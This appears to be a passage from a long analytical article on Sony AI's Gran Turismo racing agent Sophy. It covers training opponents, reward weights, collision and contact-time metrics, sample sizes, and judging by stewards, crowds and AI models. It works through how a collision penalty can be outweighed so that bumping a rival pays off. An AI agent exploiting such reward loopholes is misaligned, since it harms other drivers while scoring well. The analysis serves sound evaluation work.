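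Part of the first improvement came from the information Sophy received. An agent that can't tell where the other cars are is better off staying away from them. At one stage, Sophy sensed opponents through up to 24 virtual rays, each measuring the distance to the nearest car in its path. A car between two rays could go undetected, and distance alone didn't show whether the car ahead was slowing down.

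The team also tried dividing the space around the agent into a grid, but each cell could hold details of only one opponent, so the grid left out any second car in the same cell. They settled on two lists, one for cars ahead and one for cars behind, with the position, velocity and acceleration of each car. The lists covered 60 m ahead and 20 m behind. At Sarthe, the team extended the forward range to 75 m, which a car travelling at 300 km/h covers in 0.9 seconds.

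Sony AI illustrates the result with a moment from the October event, in which Sophy is side by side with an opponent on a straight. The agent estimates a much higher future reward for continuing straight, even with the cars very close, than for steering into the opponent. An agent that had learned only to avoid contact would have rated both actions badly.

### Why racing against itself was not enough

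Training opponents mattered because an agent can run into a human who brakes early. As a rough example with invented numbers, suppose two cars approach a corner at the same speed, 4 m apart, and the agent behind drives as if both will brake at the same moment. Each car loses 15 m/s for every second of braking. If the human in front brakes 0.2 seconds early, that car is already 3 m/s slower when the agent brakes. Both cars then slow down at the same rate, so the agent keeps closing at 3 m/s and reaches the human's bumper about 1.4 seconds after the human first braked.

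A sensible driver leaves a gap to other cars to avoid collisions. But in plain self-play, leaving that gap only loses distance, so the agent learns to close it.

In chess and Go, a player's mistake can only help the opponent, but in racing, as Wurman and colleagues point out, a driver's poor choice can get somebody else penalised. Becoming stronger through self-play therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent is safe to race against.

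Their remedy was a mixed field of opponents that included hand-picked agents from earlier experiments and the game's slower built-in AI. To test how much this mix mattered, Sony AI trained five agents from scratch with each of three sets of opponents, then raced them at Sarthe against the October Sophy. A race awards 39 points in total, so 19.5 is a tie.

| Training opponents | Team score | Conduct |
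|---|---|---|
| Built-in AI and well-behaved trained agents | Best of the three | Fewest questionable collisions |
| Built-in AI only | Middling | Responsible for many collisions |
| Trained agents prone to causing accidents | Not very competitive | Avoided opponents |

The built-in drivers behaved too much alike to prepare an agent for other opponents. Near the accident-prone opponents, collisions were likely whatever the agent did, so it learned to keep away, which Sony AI compares to learned helplessness. The comparison reproduced both of the team's earlier failures by changing the opponents but not the penalties, so a designer can't predict an agent's conduct from its reward function alone.

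The test probably favoured the mixed group somewhat, because those agents had trained against the same range of opponents as the October Sophy they were racing. Neither the paper nor the blog post reports on a group trained purely by self-play, so the claim that self-play was inadequate rests only on the team's experience and a convincing explanation.

An agent can also look better than it is if it is tested against the opponents it trained with. Lee, Seno and colleagues (2025), in *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo 7*, trained a version of Sophy exclusively against the built-in AI and tested it against the same AI. At Sarthe, it spent less time in contact with other cars than their new agent did. That result is weak evidence of how it would treat a human, or even another trained agent.

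Even with varied opponents, some situations are too rare for the agent to learn from. A slingshot pass, in which a driver gains speed in the slipstream of the car ahead before pulling out, may come up only a few times in a race. If the car ahead always keeps right, the agent learns to pass only on the left. The team therefore started some training runs in preset situations and used simple controllers to make opponents follow chosen paths. At Sarthe, they also saved the moments just before the agent lost control of its car and had it practise from those points.

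All of Sophy's training opponents could see every nearby car, including those behind them. Wurman and colleagues mention this to explain why Sophy did not deliberately exploit human blind spots. But it also meant that Sophy got no practice at allowing for a driver who turns in because they haven't seen Sophy's car.

The start at Sarthe was the hardest to get right. Eight copies of Sophy could get through the first chicane fairly smoothly, but with humans in the field the start was always chaotic. After trying many reward functions, the team used two policies for the October race, one that started well and a slightly more competitive one that took over after 2,100 m. The Sophy in first place still collided with a human in the first chicane and fell to last, before recovering to win. The same drivers then ran a friendly rematch in which Sophy used the starting policy for the whole race. The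 results were similar, so the more competitive policy seems to have made little difference, at least in that one race.

### When a bump still pays

Collision penalties put a price on contact, and whether it is high enough depends on what contact can gain. Lee and colleagues' new agent, which drives from camera images, makes it possible to work out an example. Its reward function borrows its racing terms from Sophy's, and they published the weights:

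- 6.0 for touching another car
- 0.5 times the square of the speed difference between the cars
- 3.0 for each metre gained on an opponent
- 1.0 for each metre of the agent's own progress

Suppose that the agent touches a car for one step, a tenth of a second, with a speed difference of 3 m/s. The cost is

6.0 + 0.5 × 3² = 10.5

If the agent's own progress stays the same, the bump increases its net reward when the agent gains more than 10.5 / 3.0 = 3.5 m on the other car, less than the length of most cars, compared with staying clear.

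This answer depends heavily on the unit of speed, which Lee and colleagues don't state. Metres per second is the natural reading, since distances are in metres. But if the game uses km/h, the same bump has a speed difference of 10.8 and a penalty of about 64.3, and the agent must gain 21.4 m to offset it.

| Speed difference | Cost if speed is in m/s | Gain needed | Cost if speed is in km/h | Gain needed |
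|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 6.5 | 2.2 m | 12.5 | 4.2 m |
| 3 m/s | 10.5 | 3.5 m | 64.3 | 21.4 m |
| 5 m/s | 18.5 | 6.2 m | 168 | 56 m |
| 10 m/s | 56 | 18.7 m | 654 | 218 m |

If the penalties apply at every step, longer contact also increases the total penalty. Three steps of contact at the same speed difference would triple it to 31.5, and the agent would need to gain 10.5 m to offset this.

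Reinforcement learning also discounts later rewards. Lee and colleagues multiply a reward by 0.9896 for every step of delay, which reduces its value by about 10% after one second. The agent receives the penalty for contact immediately but gains ground gradually. If it gains the ground evenly over the next two seconds, the break-even point rises from 3.5 m to about 3.9 m.

Lost speed changes the calculation most. If the agent hits a rival of equal weight in a straight line while travelling 3 m/s faster, and both cars end up at the same speed, the agent loses 1.5 m/s and the rival gains 1.5 m/s. The agent loses 10.5 points as a result. If a bump sets the agent back 2 m, it must gain 4.2 m on the rival to break even. If two more cars are in range, they each gain 2 m on the agent as well, so it must gain 8.2 m on the rival.

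The concern is a bump that makes the other driver lose control, which Wurman and colleagues say even a small touch at the wrong moment can do. Suppose the rival starts 5 m ahead, measured between the centres of the cars, and spins off. The agent collects the passing bonus until the rival is 20 m behind and drops out of range, a gain of 25 m worth 75 points. If speed is measured in m/s, a one-step hit would gain the agent more points than it lost at any speed difference up to about 11.7 m/s (42 km/h), ignoring discounting and lost speed.

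This calculation qualifies Sony AI's statement that the any-collision penalty prevented Sophy from finding loopholes. At these weights, a contact that no other term covers carries a penalty of 6 points, equal to the reward for gaining 2 m on a rival, so the agent still comes out ahead if the contact gains it more than that. The calculation doesn't show that Lee and colleagues' agent learned to ram rivals. The agent would first have to discover a bump that works reliably, and a failed attempt can put its own car off the track. The 2021 weights may also have been different.

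With the same weights, raising the collision penalty far enough could make waiting by the side of the track the agent's better choice. The agent loses points for letting a rival through only while that car travels from 20 m behind it to 40 m ahead. At 3 points per metre, that is at most 180 points per car. With seven opponents, the agent would lose at most 1,260 points by pulling over, plus the progress it misses while parked. At 6 points per step of contact, it would take 210 steps to lose 1,260 points in collisions, but at 600 points per step it would take three.

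Designers could also withhold the passing bonus when the agent overtakes a car it has just hit, much as racing drivers give back a place they took unfairly. Wurman and colleagues switched off the bonus in the first and last chicanes at Sarthe to strongly discourage the agent from cutting corners to gain position. Using this approach for collisions would need testing, because an agent could still benefit from disrupting a rival's race or delaying one car so that it could catch another.

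### Sophy since 2021

The reward function has continued to change. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025), which mainly studies rewards written by language models, lists the reward terms for the version of Sophy used as a comparison. They include a constant penalty for any collision and a "complex penalty that tries to determine collision fault", which penalizes the squared speed difference if the agent is to blame. Fault therefore affects the reward again, but the constant penalty applies to every collision. The paper doesn't give the weights or explain how the program determines fault.

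Sophy's first public release, in February 2023, was a limited-time mode in Gran Turismo 7. Wurman told Digital Trends that Polyphony Digital wanted Sophy to set an example of good racing style, so the team trained it to stay within the track's lines more. In 2021 it had sometimes put two wheels on the grass, which was legal in the game but unrealistic. Spranger described the new version as "competitive but polite" and said it would not divebomb players, which means braking very late to lunge down the inside of a corner.

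The permanent version 2.0 followed that November, with 340 cars on nine tracks, according to Gran Turismo. Version 2.1 arrived in March 2025 and brought Sophy to the game's custom races. Sony AI (2025) says players can choose from 19 tracks, modify and tune Sophy's cars, and set how quickly it uses tyres and fuel. It also says training gave the agent "greater levels of sportsmanship, finesse, and temperament", but reports no measurements of them.

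Version 3.0 came out in December 2025 as part of the Power Pack, a paid add-on for the PlayStation 5. Gran Turismo's *In Pursuit Of The True Racing Experience* (2025) advertised "close quarters tail-to-nose racing", and PlayStation Blog's *Gran Turismo 7 Power Pack DLC coming December 4* advertised "fierce competition and realistic AI behavior". Both descriptions come from the companies selling the game. Racing tail-to-nose leaves little room to react when the car ahead brakes early, so version 3.0 may well need better judgement than its predecessors.

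Sony AI's five-year history covers all the releases up to 3.0 but gives no collision figure for any of them. The 2021 results don't show how often the released versions collide, because they come from agents that raced in three combinations of car and track. Sony AI says that Sophy now supports well over 500 cars and has begun to drive on dirt and snow. A player can also give it a car with unfamiliar tuning and worn tyres. Lee and colleagues and Ma and colleagues published contact times in 2025, but for research agents racing the built-in AI, not for the released versions racing people.

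## Measuring conduct with collision counts and contact time

Gran Turismo reports when two cars touch, so a program can count an agent's contacts over thousands of races without anyone watching a replay. The total is a proxy measure that stands in for a judgement of conduct, but two agents with the same total may have behaved very differently.

### Contacts, seconds and track limits

The simplest proxy is the number of contacts. Counting them requires a rule for when one contact ends and the next begins, because two cars may touch, separate for a tenth of a second and touch again. *Context-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Racing* (2025) avoids the problem by counting how many of 50 test runs ended in a collision with another car. Neither count reflects who was at fault, so an agent scores the same whether it rams a rival or is rammed. Both counts also exclude blocking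 without contact.

Contact time is the total time an agent's car spends touching other cars during a race. Lee and colleagues used it to track sportsmanship. It distinguishes a brush from a long shove, but it doesn't account for fault and is a poor guide to harm. A 0.1-second tap on a rear corner can spin a car off the track, but two cars that lean on each other for two seconds along a straight and then carry on add 20 times as much contact time.

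Ma and colleagues use time off course as a second proxy for sportsmanship. It mainly detects corner-cutting. According to Wurman and colleagues, the game counts a car as off course when at least three of its tyres are out of bounds. This measure doesn't assign fault either, because if an agent forces a rival onto the grass, only the rival's total goes up.

In their ablations, Wurman and colleagues count "questionable collisions" as a rough measure of possible penalties. This count comes closest to measuring fault, but the paper gives no formula for it and doesn't report how often stewards agreed with it. It also misses cases where a driver forces a rival off the track without touching the car.

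Collision counts and contact time work best as a first filter. Wurman and colleagues saved thousands of policies during training and kept those with the best trade-offs between lap time, time off course and collisions, so people reviewed only a short list.

### Ratings for human drivers

Online racing services have applied similar measures to people for years. iRacing's *Official Sporting Code* (2025), the rulebook of one such service, lists the incident points that its software gives drivers on paved tracks:

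- 0 for light contact with another driver
- 1 for putting wheels off the racing surface
- 2 for losing control or hitting an object
- 4 for heavy contact with another driver

iRacing penalizes heavy contact on dirt by only 2 points, explaining that drivers there often accept contact as part of the racing. The penalty for the same contact therefore varies with the community's norms.

The software does not determine who caused an incident. If two drivers touch lightly and one of them then has a heavy collision, the other can also receive 4 points. A series may also set a limit, such as 17 points, at which the software removes a driver from the race, even one who did nothing wrong.

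In iRacing, incident points feed into a Safety Rating between 0.00 and 4.99, which depends on how many corners a driver completes per incident. Blocking doesn't affect this rating, even after a successful protest, so a habitual blocker could have an excellent one. The sporting code defines blocking as actively adjusting one's line in response to a pursuing driver, which is stricter than the FIA's allowance of one move and doesn't require contact. Someone has to protest the blocking within seven days and provide evidence. These details come from the September 2025 edition, and iRacing last updated the code in March 2026.

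Gran Turismo 7 has a Sportsmanship Rating with six grades, from E up to S. According to Gran Turismo's *Rewards and Ratings*, players start at B, gain points for completing sections of a race without incident and lose points for things like collisions. A player whose rating is too low can't raise their Driver Rating, which measures speed. The manual doesn't explain how the game treats fault, and it doesn't mention blocking.

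Gamepressure's *Gran Turismo Sport* guide warned that players of that game, the previous one in the series, could lose rating when somebody else hit them. The penalty system, which is separate from the rating, seems to have started by penalising every car in a collision and later moved towards judging collisions by their aftermath, according to GTPlanet's *GT Sport’s Penalty System is “Not Adequate Yet”, Says Kazunori Yamauchi*. GTPlanet also mentions players who manipulated the system to get others penalised. Judging by the aftermath allows this. For example, if a program treats the car that loses more speed as the victim, a driver can lift off the throttle after a light touch to look like the victim.

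Polyphony Digital also kept changing the rules. It adjusted the criteria for the Sportsmanship Rating in March 2018, according to Gran Turismo's *Update Notice (12 March)* (2018). That July it stopped penalising light contact and dropped the stricter collision criteria for faster drivers, according to Gran Turismo's *Penalty Judgement Algorithm Update Notice* (2018). In 2021 it stopped differences between players' internet connections from triggering severe penalties, according to Gran Turismo's *Notice* (2021). A researcher comparing two agents tested years apart should therefore keep the raw recordings and score both agents with the same rules.

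The ratings serve mainly to put similar drivers in the same race. Gran Turismo's *How to Enjoy Fair and Fun Online Racing* says the Sportsmanship Rating shows how "well-mannered" a player is and that the game uses it for matchmaking. Matchmaking by rating gives some players a reason to want a bad one. Gamepressure advised trophy hunters that the quickest way to collect wins was to race with the lowest ratings, against less experienced drivers. iRacing bans deliberately lowering a rating, which it calls "tanking".

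### A champion's worst race as the pass mark

Lee and colleagues used contact time to screen versions of their camera-driven agent. They tested each saved version (checkpoint) in 500 four-lap races. The agent started last of 20 cars, and the built-in AI drove the other 19. For each of three training runs, they considered only the checkpoints with less contact time than the human champion's worst result, and chose the one with the largest winning margin.

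The champion was Mikail Hizal, who has won several Gran Turismo world titles. He had unlimited practice and then three attempts on each track, and he restarted any attempt in which he spun out.

At Sarthe, the chosen agent met this standard but still had more contact than Hizal overall. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to randomness in the game, since even identical starts can diverge widely after the first corner, where most of the collisions happened. Randomness explains why results vary from race to race, but it affected Hizal's races too, so it doesn't explain why the agent's results were generally worse unless Hizal was lucky in his three attempts.

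The pass mark is lenient because it is the champion's worst contact time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that his times in three races are 0.5, 1.0 and 3.0 seconds. He averages 1.5 seconds, yet an agent that averages 2.9 seconds passes. Collecting more human data can make the test easier but never harder, because the worst of 30 races is at least as bad as the worst of the first three. The mark is also unstable. If the champion drove a fourth race in the same form, there would be a one-in-four chance that it was his worst so far and failed the test.

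The restarts may have made it stricter, though. Drivers often spin because of contact, so discarding those attempts could have removed some of Hizal's worst races.

Passing shows only that the agent, driving one car on one track against built-in drivers, touched other cars for less time than one champion did in his worst accepted race. It doesn't show who caused the contact or how the agent would treat people. A better test would compare the agent's average with that of several good drivers, and its worst 5% of races with their worst 5%. The worst races need separate attention because Lee and colleagues' main chart concentrates on the middle half of the results. An agent that pushed another driver off the track in one race out of 20 could look the same on that chart as one that never did.

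When researchers test many checkpoints, some will pass by luck, and the one they choose may be one of these. Racing the chosen checkpoint in new races and reporting only those results would correct for this.

### Counting encounters instead of laps

An agent can also lower its contact time by staying away from other cars. Dividing contact time by laps doesn't correct for this, and neither does dividing by corners, as iRacing does, because a corner taken alone counts as much as one taken side by side. A driver who drops to the back at the start and laps alone will improve their Safety Rating.

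Evaluators should divide an agent's collision count by the number of chances it had to collide, for example by counting close encounters. An encounter might begin when another car comes within 10 m and end when the gap has stayed above 20 m for two seconds. Using two distances prevents a car that hovers around 10 m from being counted as dozens of encounters.

In this invented example, a reviewer has already decided which contacts were each agent's fault:

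| | Agent that avoids traffic | Agent that races |
|---|---|---|
| Laps | 100 | 100 |
| Close encounters | 20 | 300 |
| Contacts it caused | 4 | 15 |
| Contacts caused per 100 laps | 4 | 15 |
| Contacts caused per 100 encounters | 20 | 5 |

The agent that avoids traffic has just over a quarter as many collisions per lap as the other agent, but it is four times as likely to hit a racer it meets. A person racing alongside it will care more about the chance of being hit than about its collisions per lap.

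Some encounters are harder than others, so a fair comparison has to report straights and corners separately. Suppose two agents both cause contact in 2% of encounters on straights and 10% in corners. Over 100 encounters each, the first will cause about 2.8 contacts if 90 are on straights, while the second will cause about 9.2 if 90 are in corners, even though their conduct is identical. The comparison should also separate attacking from defending, since an agent could inflate its number of encounters by following other cars harmlessly at 9 m.

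Several researchers report a measure of exposure alongside collisions. *Context-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Racing* reports overtakes but subtracts one each time a rival passes the agent, so an agent that swaps places with a rival ten times scores zero, the same as one that never encountered a rival. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, measured aggressive and timid Gran Turismo 7 agents by their collisions, overtaking attempts and finishing positions. Overtaking attempts are a more useful measure of exposure than net overtakes because an agent can also hit a rival during a failed pass.

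*SGTP* (2026) tests a racing planner. It reports the share of opponents the car has passed by the end and how many of its wins were free of collisions. The second figure covers only wins, so a car that won ten races cleanly and crashed out of the other 90 would have a perfect score. Readers therefore also need the number of wins.

### How many races are enough

At Sarthe in October 2021, Sophy received two penalties and the human team received one. This is weak evidence that Sophy drove worse, because three penalties can't be split evenly between two teams. Even if both teams were equally prone to penalties, one of them would have received at least two of the three.

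By the usual standard, a difference counts as evidence if equal teams would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. Six penalties to none would meet this standard, since equal teams would produce a split that lopsided in 2 of 64 cases, or about 3%. If one team got twice as many penalties as the other, the tally would have to reach 28 to 14, which would take 14 races at three penalties a race between them. Even these figures assume that the penalties are independent, which they aren't if one first-corner pile-up produces several.

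A clean record is also weaker evidence than it looks. Let p be the chance that an agent commits at least one offence in a race. The chance of n clean races in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest value of p that still gives such a run a 5% chance satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The solution is the upper limit on the offence rate at 95% confidence. For large n, it is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

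| Races with no offence | Offence rate that the record can't rule out |
|---|---|
| 10 | About 26% of races (3/n gives 30%) |
| 50 | About 6% |
| 500 | About 0.6% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% |

An agent that offends in 1% of its races would complete a 50-race test without an offence about 60% of the time. A released game can host far more races than that in a day, so players would soon encounter the behaviour the test missed.

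Large tests are practical against computer drivers but not against people. Gran Turismo runs in real time, and a lap of Sarthe takes roughly 200 seconds, so 500 four-lap races take about 110 hours. Lee and colleagues trained on 20 consoles, which could run such a test in under six hours, but a human champion would need almost three working weeks. That probably explains why Hizal drove only three races per track. With so few races, the human results are less certain than the agent's, and running the agent more times doesn't change that.

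Extra races with one checkpoint also don't show how reliably the training method produces a well-behaved agent. Each training run is only one data point on that question, and Lee and colleagues had three runs.

Encounters within a race also influence each other. If a bump at the start leaves the agent in the middle of the pack, the agent will have more encounters and probably more contacts over the next lap. Researchers can still report contacts per encounter, but they should calculate the uncertainty from the variation between races. Treating 500 races with 30 encounters each as 15,000 independent trials would make the result look much more precise than it is.

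### Choosing what to test

Most of a full race reveals little about conduct, so testers can learn more from short preset situations. At 20 seconds each, 500 of them take less than three hours on one console, which is short enough for several human drivers to try the same ones. Wurman and colleagues used preset scenarios for part of their selection process, scoring saved policies on starts, slipstreaming and other tactically important situations.

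Crowded starts should be tested separately, since Sophy's developers found the start at Sarthe hard to get right and Lee and colleagues' agent had most of its collisions there at the first corner. The agent should start from the front, middle and back of the grid, because a leader mostly has to avoid cutting across other cars, while a driver at the back has to avoid running into them. The results should list contact at the start separately, because an unavoidable pile-up may otherwise hide an agent's habit of hitting other cars later in the race.

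For opponents who brake early, the tester has to choose the gap between the cars carefully. Suppose that both cars arrive at the same speed, brake equally hard and lose 30 m/s for the corner. If the car in front brakes t seconds before the car behind, the gap shrinks by

30 × t metres

If the opponent brakes 0.2 seconds early, the gap shrinks by 6 m. An agent that starts 10 m behind will pass this test without reacting, while one that starts 4 m behind has to leave more room or respond to the car in front. The opponent should brake early in a few runs, chosen at random, and normally in the rest, so that the agent can't prepare for it. The normal runs also show whether the agent still tries to overtake, since an agent that avoids every collision by dropping back 20 m before each corner is too cautious to race.

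A provocative opponent might brake for no reason on a straight, move across in the braking zone or lean on the agent in a corner. Some of these incidents will end in contact whatever the agent does, so the collision count needs a baseline from human drivers. If skilled drivers make contact in 30 out of 100 such runs, an agent that makes contact in 28 has done nothing unusual. Wurman and colleagues trained some agents against aggressive opponents but don't report testing how the October Sophy responded to deliberate provocation.

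The tester should also check whether the agent retaliates after a collision. Sophy acts on the current state of the race and has no memory of who hit it a lap ago. Lee and colleagues' agent has a memory to keep track of cars that have left its camera view, so it could in principle treat a rival differently after a collision. A tester could compare how often the agent touches the same opponent with and without an earlier bump from that opponent.

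Provocation can also be legal. To test for weaving, the tester needs an attacker who seriously tries to get past.

Some opponents should be ones the agent has never trained with. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes agents from a single training run that raced each other without collisions because they had learned to coordinate. When identical copies of one agent raced each other, they completed only about 60% of the race on average. Agents that had trained against a more diverse set of opponents did much better.

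Results from preset situations don't give an overall offence rate, because the tester decides how often each situation occurs. If an agent hits 20% of drivers who brake early, and one encounter in 50 involves early braking, those collisions happen in 0.4% of encounters. Recordings of human races can show how often each situation occurs. They should come from the drivers the agent will race, since beginners probably brake early far more often than champions.

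## Judging conduct with stewards, test drivers and AI models

Sony AI used collision counts to help discard the worst versions of Sophy, but people chose the version that raced. They had to choose because training never produced a single best policy. Wurman and colleagues found that even after performance levelled off, each newly saved policy differed a little from the last. It might pass slightly better in the slipstream, for example, but handle a chicane slightly worse.

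### How Sony AI chose which Sophy to race

The team narrowed the field in five stages:

1. Each saved policy drove one race against other AI agents. The team dropped the weaker policies using figures such as lap times and collisions.
2. The remaining policies drove an "n-athlon", a fixed set of scenarios that measured lap speed and skills such as starting and using the slipstream. The team combined the scores in one ranked spreadsheet.
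3. A committee went through the spreadsheet, plots and videos, and picked a few policies that seemed the most competitive and the best behaved.
4. Every pair of those policies met in several races, with the same team scoring as the public event and a check on collisions. The committee kept the ones that seemed likeliest to beat the humans without collecting penalties.
5. The finalists raced test drivers at Polyphony Digital, whose subjective reports counted in the final decision.

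This order saves human time, but because the first stage uses only numbers, it could discard a fair driver that other agents kept running into before anyone watched its races. Passing an unfair driver is less serious, because the committee and the test drivers can still reject a policy that blocks others without touching them.

Test drivers can report things that a video doesn't show. If a driver lifts off the throttle to avoid a crash, the replay shows only that the cars never touched, and only the driver knows why he lifted. But drivers' impressions also mix an agent's manners with its speed. Emily Jones, one of the champions who tried to beat Sophy's lap times, said that competing with it made her feel a little powerless, according to Scientific American's *AI Outraces Human Champs at the Video Game Gran Turismo* (2022). Takuma Miyazono, who raced for the human team, spoke of "a kind of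 friendly rivalry". Neither remark shows whether Sophy left enough room in the corners. It would be better to ask drivers about particular events, such as whether they ever gave up a line to avoid being hit, and to do so before anyone announces the results.

The team chose the separate starting policy for Sarthe in a similar way. Some bumping was normal there with humans in the field, so the test drivers could only require an acceptable start, not a clean one. The team looked for a policy that met this standard without losing too many places. The test drivers' approval meant that a policy usually behaved acceptably, but it couldn't guarantee any single start, as the first-chicane collision in October showed.

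### The stewards' rulings in 2021

Stewards judged Sophy in public twice.

| Event | Sophy | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| July, whole event | Two collision infractions and one warning | One collision infraction |
| October, Sarthe race only | Two penalties for excessive contact | One penalty and two warnings |

The July figures come from Sony AI and the October figures from Wurman and colleagues. Adding the rows together would be a mistake because the team retrained Sophy between the events and the October row covers only the race with the most incidents. At Sarthe, Sophy had more penalties than the humans, but the humans had more rulings against them when warnings are included.

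The rulings show that officials applying the rules of a real event found Sophy's conduct tolerable, which a collision count cannot establish. However, the stewards presumably knew which four cars were Sophy, and could have been stricter or more lenient with them than with human drivers.

### How often officials agree

Raw agreement makes judges look more consistent than they are. Suppose two stewards each penalise 10% of incidents at random. They will agree 82% of the time, almost always because neither penalised anyone. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

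κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, so the two random stewards score 0.

Some of the clearest evidence about officials comes from football. *Towards AI-Powered Video Assistant Referee System (VARS) for Association Football* (2024) asked referees and players to judge the same tackles, choosing between no offence and different levels of punishment. Agreement on severity was weak among both the players (average kappa 0.223) and the referees. For 38% of the tackles, the less senior referees as a group gave three of the four possible decisions. That figure partly reflects the number of referees, since a larger group is more likely to include someone with an unusual opinion.

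Racing stewards may do better because they can check speeds and positions as well as video. They still have to decide what a driver could reasonably have expected, which no sensor records, so one steward's rulings on an agent partly reflect that steward's opinions.

### Running a panel

If researchers send a panel only collisions, it will never catch an agent that blocks or intimidates without contact. One esports series, eNASCAR (2025), reviews every incident for fault, including those that don't interrupt the race. A panel for an agent should also review some close encounters in which nothing seemed to go wrong.

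For comparison, it should also review incidents between human drivers in the same kind of race. Motorsport UK's *Providing fair play in the virtual world* explains that online races have more accidents than real ones, partly because a crash has so few consequences for the drivers. An agent that looks reckless compared with professional drivers on a real track might be ordinary by the game's standards.

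Judges shouldn't know which car the agent is driving. Removing names and giving the cars neutral colours is easy, but driving style can still reveal the agent. Wurman and colleagues show that Sophy's steering and pedal inputs are visibly less smooth than a human champion's. The organisers can check whether the blinding worked by seeing how well the judges can guess afterwards which car the agent drove.

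The replay has to start early enough to show what led to the contact. INDYCAR (2026) penalised a driver after its March race in Arlington because footage and data that officials didn't have during the race showed that the No. 8 car had hit the No. 6, setting off an incident involving a third car. A clip that began at the last impact would have made the wrong driver look responsible. A reasonable default is to start the replay ten seconds before the first contact and include a list of any earlier contacts between the same drivers, in case one of them was retaliating.

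Stewards also consider the harm that follows a contact, but a spectacular crash can make an ordinary misjudgement look reckless. The organisers can pause the replay just after the contact, ask who was at fault, and then play the rest before asking how serious it was.

For fault, the judges need at least these options:

- mainly the first driver
- mainly the second driver
- a racing incident, meaning that neither driver was mainly to blame
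- not enough evidence to decide

Without the third option, "racing incident", judges have to blame someone for contacts that were nobody's fault. If 40 of 100 contacts between an agent and a human were racing incidents, judges forced to pick a culprit might split them evenly and wrongly blame the agent for 20. The fourth option is for contacts where the evidence is unclear, so that the agent isn't cleared just because a camera angle is missing.

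Several judges should decide each case separately before they discuss it. Suppose there are two possible verdicts and each judge independently picks the right one 75% of the time. A majority of three is then right 84% of the time, and a majority of five is right 90% of the time. Extra judges help much less if they all make the same mistake, for example because none of them can see the car that started the collision.

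For *RefereeBench*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) recruited about 30 certified referees to label clips from 11 sports. A second referee reviewed each clip independently, and a senior referee resolved any disagreements. A racing panel could copy this procedure, but it should also keep the original votes, because a case that split the judges is poor evidence against an agent even after a senior steward has settled it.

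A panel can also check an automatic count. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which evaluates agents on analytical tasks, three experts blindly reviewed 30 decisions that a program had already scored. In six cases, at least two experts found the agent's conduct acceptable although the program had marked it wrong. A similar review of racing contacts would show how often other drivers caused the collisions counted against an agent.

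Finally, the people involved may know something the judges don't. Mital (2026), in *Steering Stewarding Calls on Track*, criticises Formula 1's review process for neglecting the parties' right to make submissions. An agent's developers could submit its logs, and a human opponent could report a frozen screen. Either submission would reveal who was driving, so the judging process should leave this evidence for an appeal, after the blind verdict.

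### Asking the crowd

Panels take a lot of labor. Box This Lap's *iRacing Handles Over 300,000 Protests Per Year* indicates the scale for one racing service. Three judges spending five minutes each on 300,000 protests would need 75,000 hours a year, or about 40 people working full time.

In 2011, Riot Games began letting players judge misconduct in its team game League of Legends. Blackburn and Kwak (2014) describe the system, called the Tribunal, in *STFU NOOB! Predicting Crowdsourced Decisions on Toxic Behavior in Online Games*. After a match, players could report somebody for offences such as verbal abuse or "intentional feeding", which means dying on purpose to help the other team. Once a player had collected hundreds of reports over dozens of matches, Riot made a case from up to five of those matches, chosen at random. Other players read the chat, the scoreboard and the reporters' comments,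 with names removed, and voted to punish or pardon. Riot limited how many cases a reviewer could see in a day, set a minimum time for each decision and let reviewers skip hard cases.

Grouping matches was a good idea because reviewers can't tell from one match whether a player is feeding or is a beginner having a terrible game. Similarly, a racing agent that brakes strangely early once could have made a mistake, but doing it five times with a rival close behind looks like a tactic. The drawback is that many people have to suffer the behaviour before anybody reviews it.

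The Tribunal's reviewers could see the final score but not how the match had unfolded, so they had to rely on the chat to work out what had happened. Blackburn and Kwak trained a program to predict the verdicts in 1.46 million cases, and the most useful predictors were the tone of the accused player's messages and the number of reports from teammates. Such a program would have little evidence for judging a racing agent that never types anything.

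Given one punished and one pardoned case, the program rated the punished one as worse about 80% of the time. It was better at recognising players the crowd had overwhelmingly pardoned (88%) than players the crowd had overwhelmingly punished (75%). Riot's staff agreed with the crowd about 80% of the time and were less lenient.

Blackburn and Kwak conclude from the two 80% figures that the program could replace the crowd with almost no loss of accuracy. This doesn't follow. The program's score measures how well it ranks cases by the crowd's verdicts, not how often it agrees with the staff. Even if it did match 80% of the crowd's verdicts, and the crowd matched 80% of the staff's, independent errors would leave the program agreeing with the staff in only

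0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of cases

Their more modest proposal, in which the program handles clear cases and people judge the rest, is better. They also point out that a wrongly punished player may leave the game permanently, while a wrongly pardoned one who keeps offending will probably come back to the Tribunal.

### A model that ranks racing agents

Ma and colleagues gave most of the judging to AI models. Their goal for the agent was a single phrase: "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". They then ran four rounds of the following process:

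1. GPT-4o, a language model, wrote ten reward functions as computer code.
2. A filter kept five, favouring those that agreed with the judge's earlier choices.
3. The team trained an agent with each of the five.
4. GPT-4.1, a vision-language model (one that accepts images as well as text), compared every pair of agents, and a statistical model turned the ten results into a ranking.
5. One of the researchers watched the winner and wrote feedback for the next round.

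The judge received each agent's first lap or first three minutes, whichever was shorter, as 15-second clips with data from the game. It described matching clips from the two agents side by side. A language model then read all the descriptions and named the better agent, with no option to call a tie.

To check these choices, ten people familiar with Gran Turismo 7 labelled pairs of agents without knowing which reward function had produced them. With two equally common answers, chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is twice the agreement rate minus 1.

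| Judge | Agreement with human labels | Kappa, if labels are balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | 78.54% | 0.57 |
| Model with game data and video | 74.14% | 0.48 |
| Model with game data only | 71.48% | 0.43 |
| Model with video only | 62.96% | 0.26 |

The full model comes close to a person. The gap of 4.4 points could be chance, because the sample contained at most 100 pairs of agents, which puts the margin of error at roughly nine percentage points either way. The model did much worse with video alone, even though the people also had only video.

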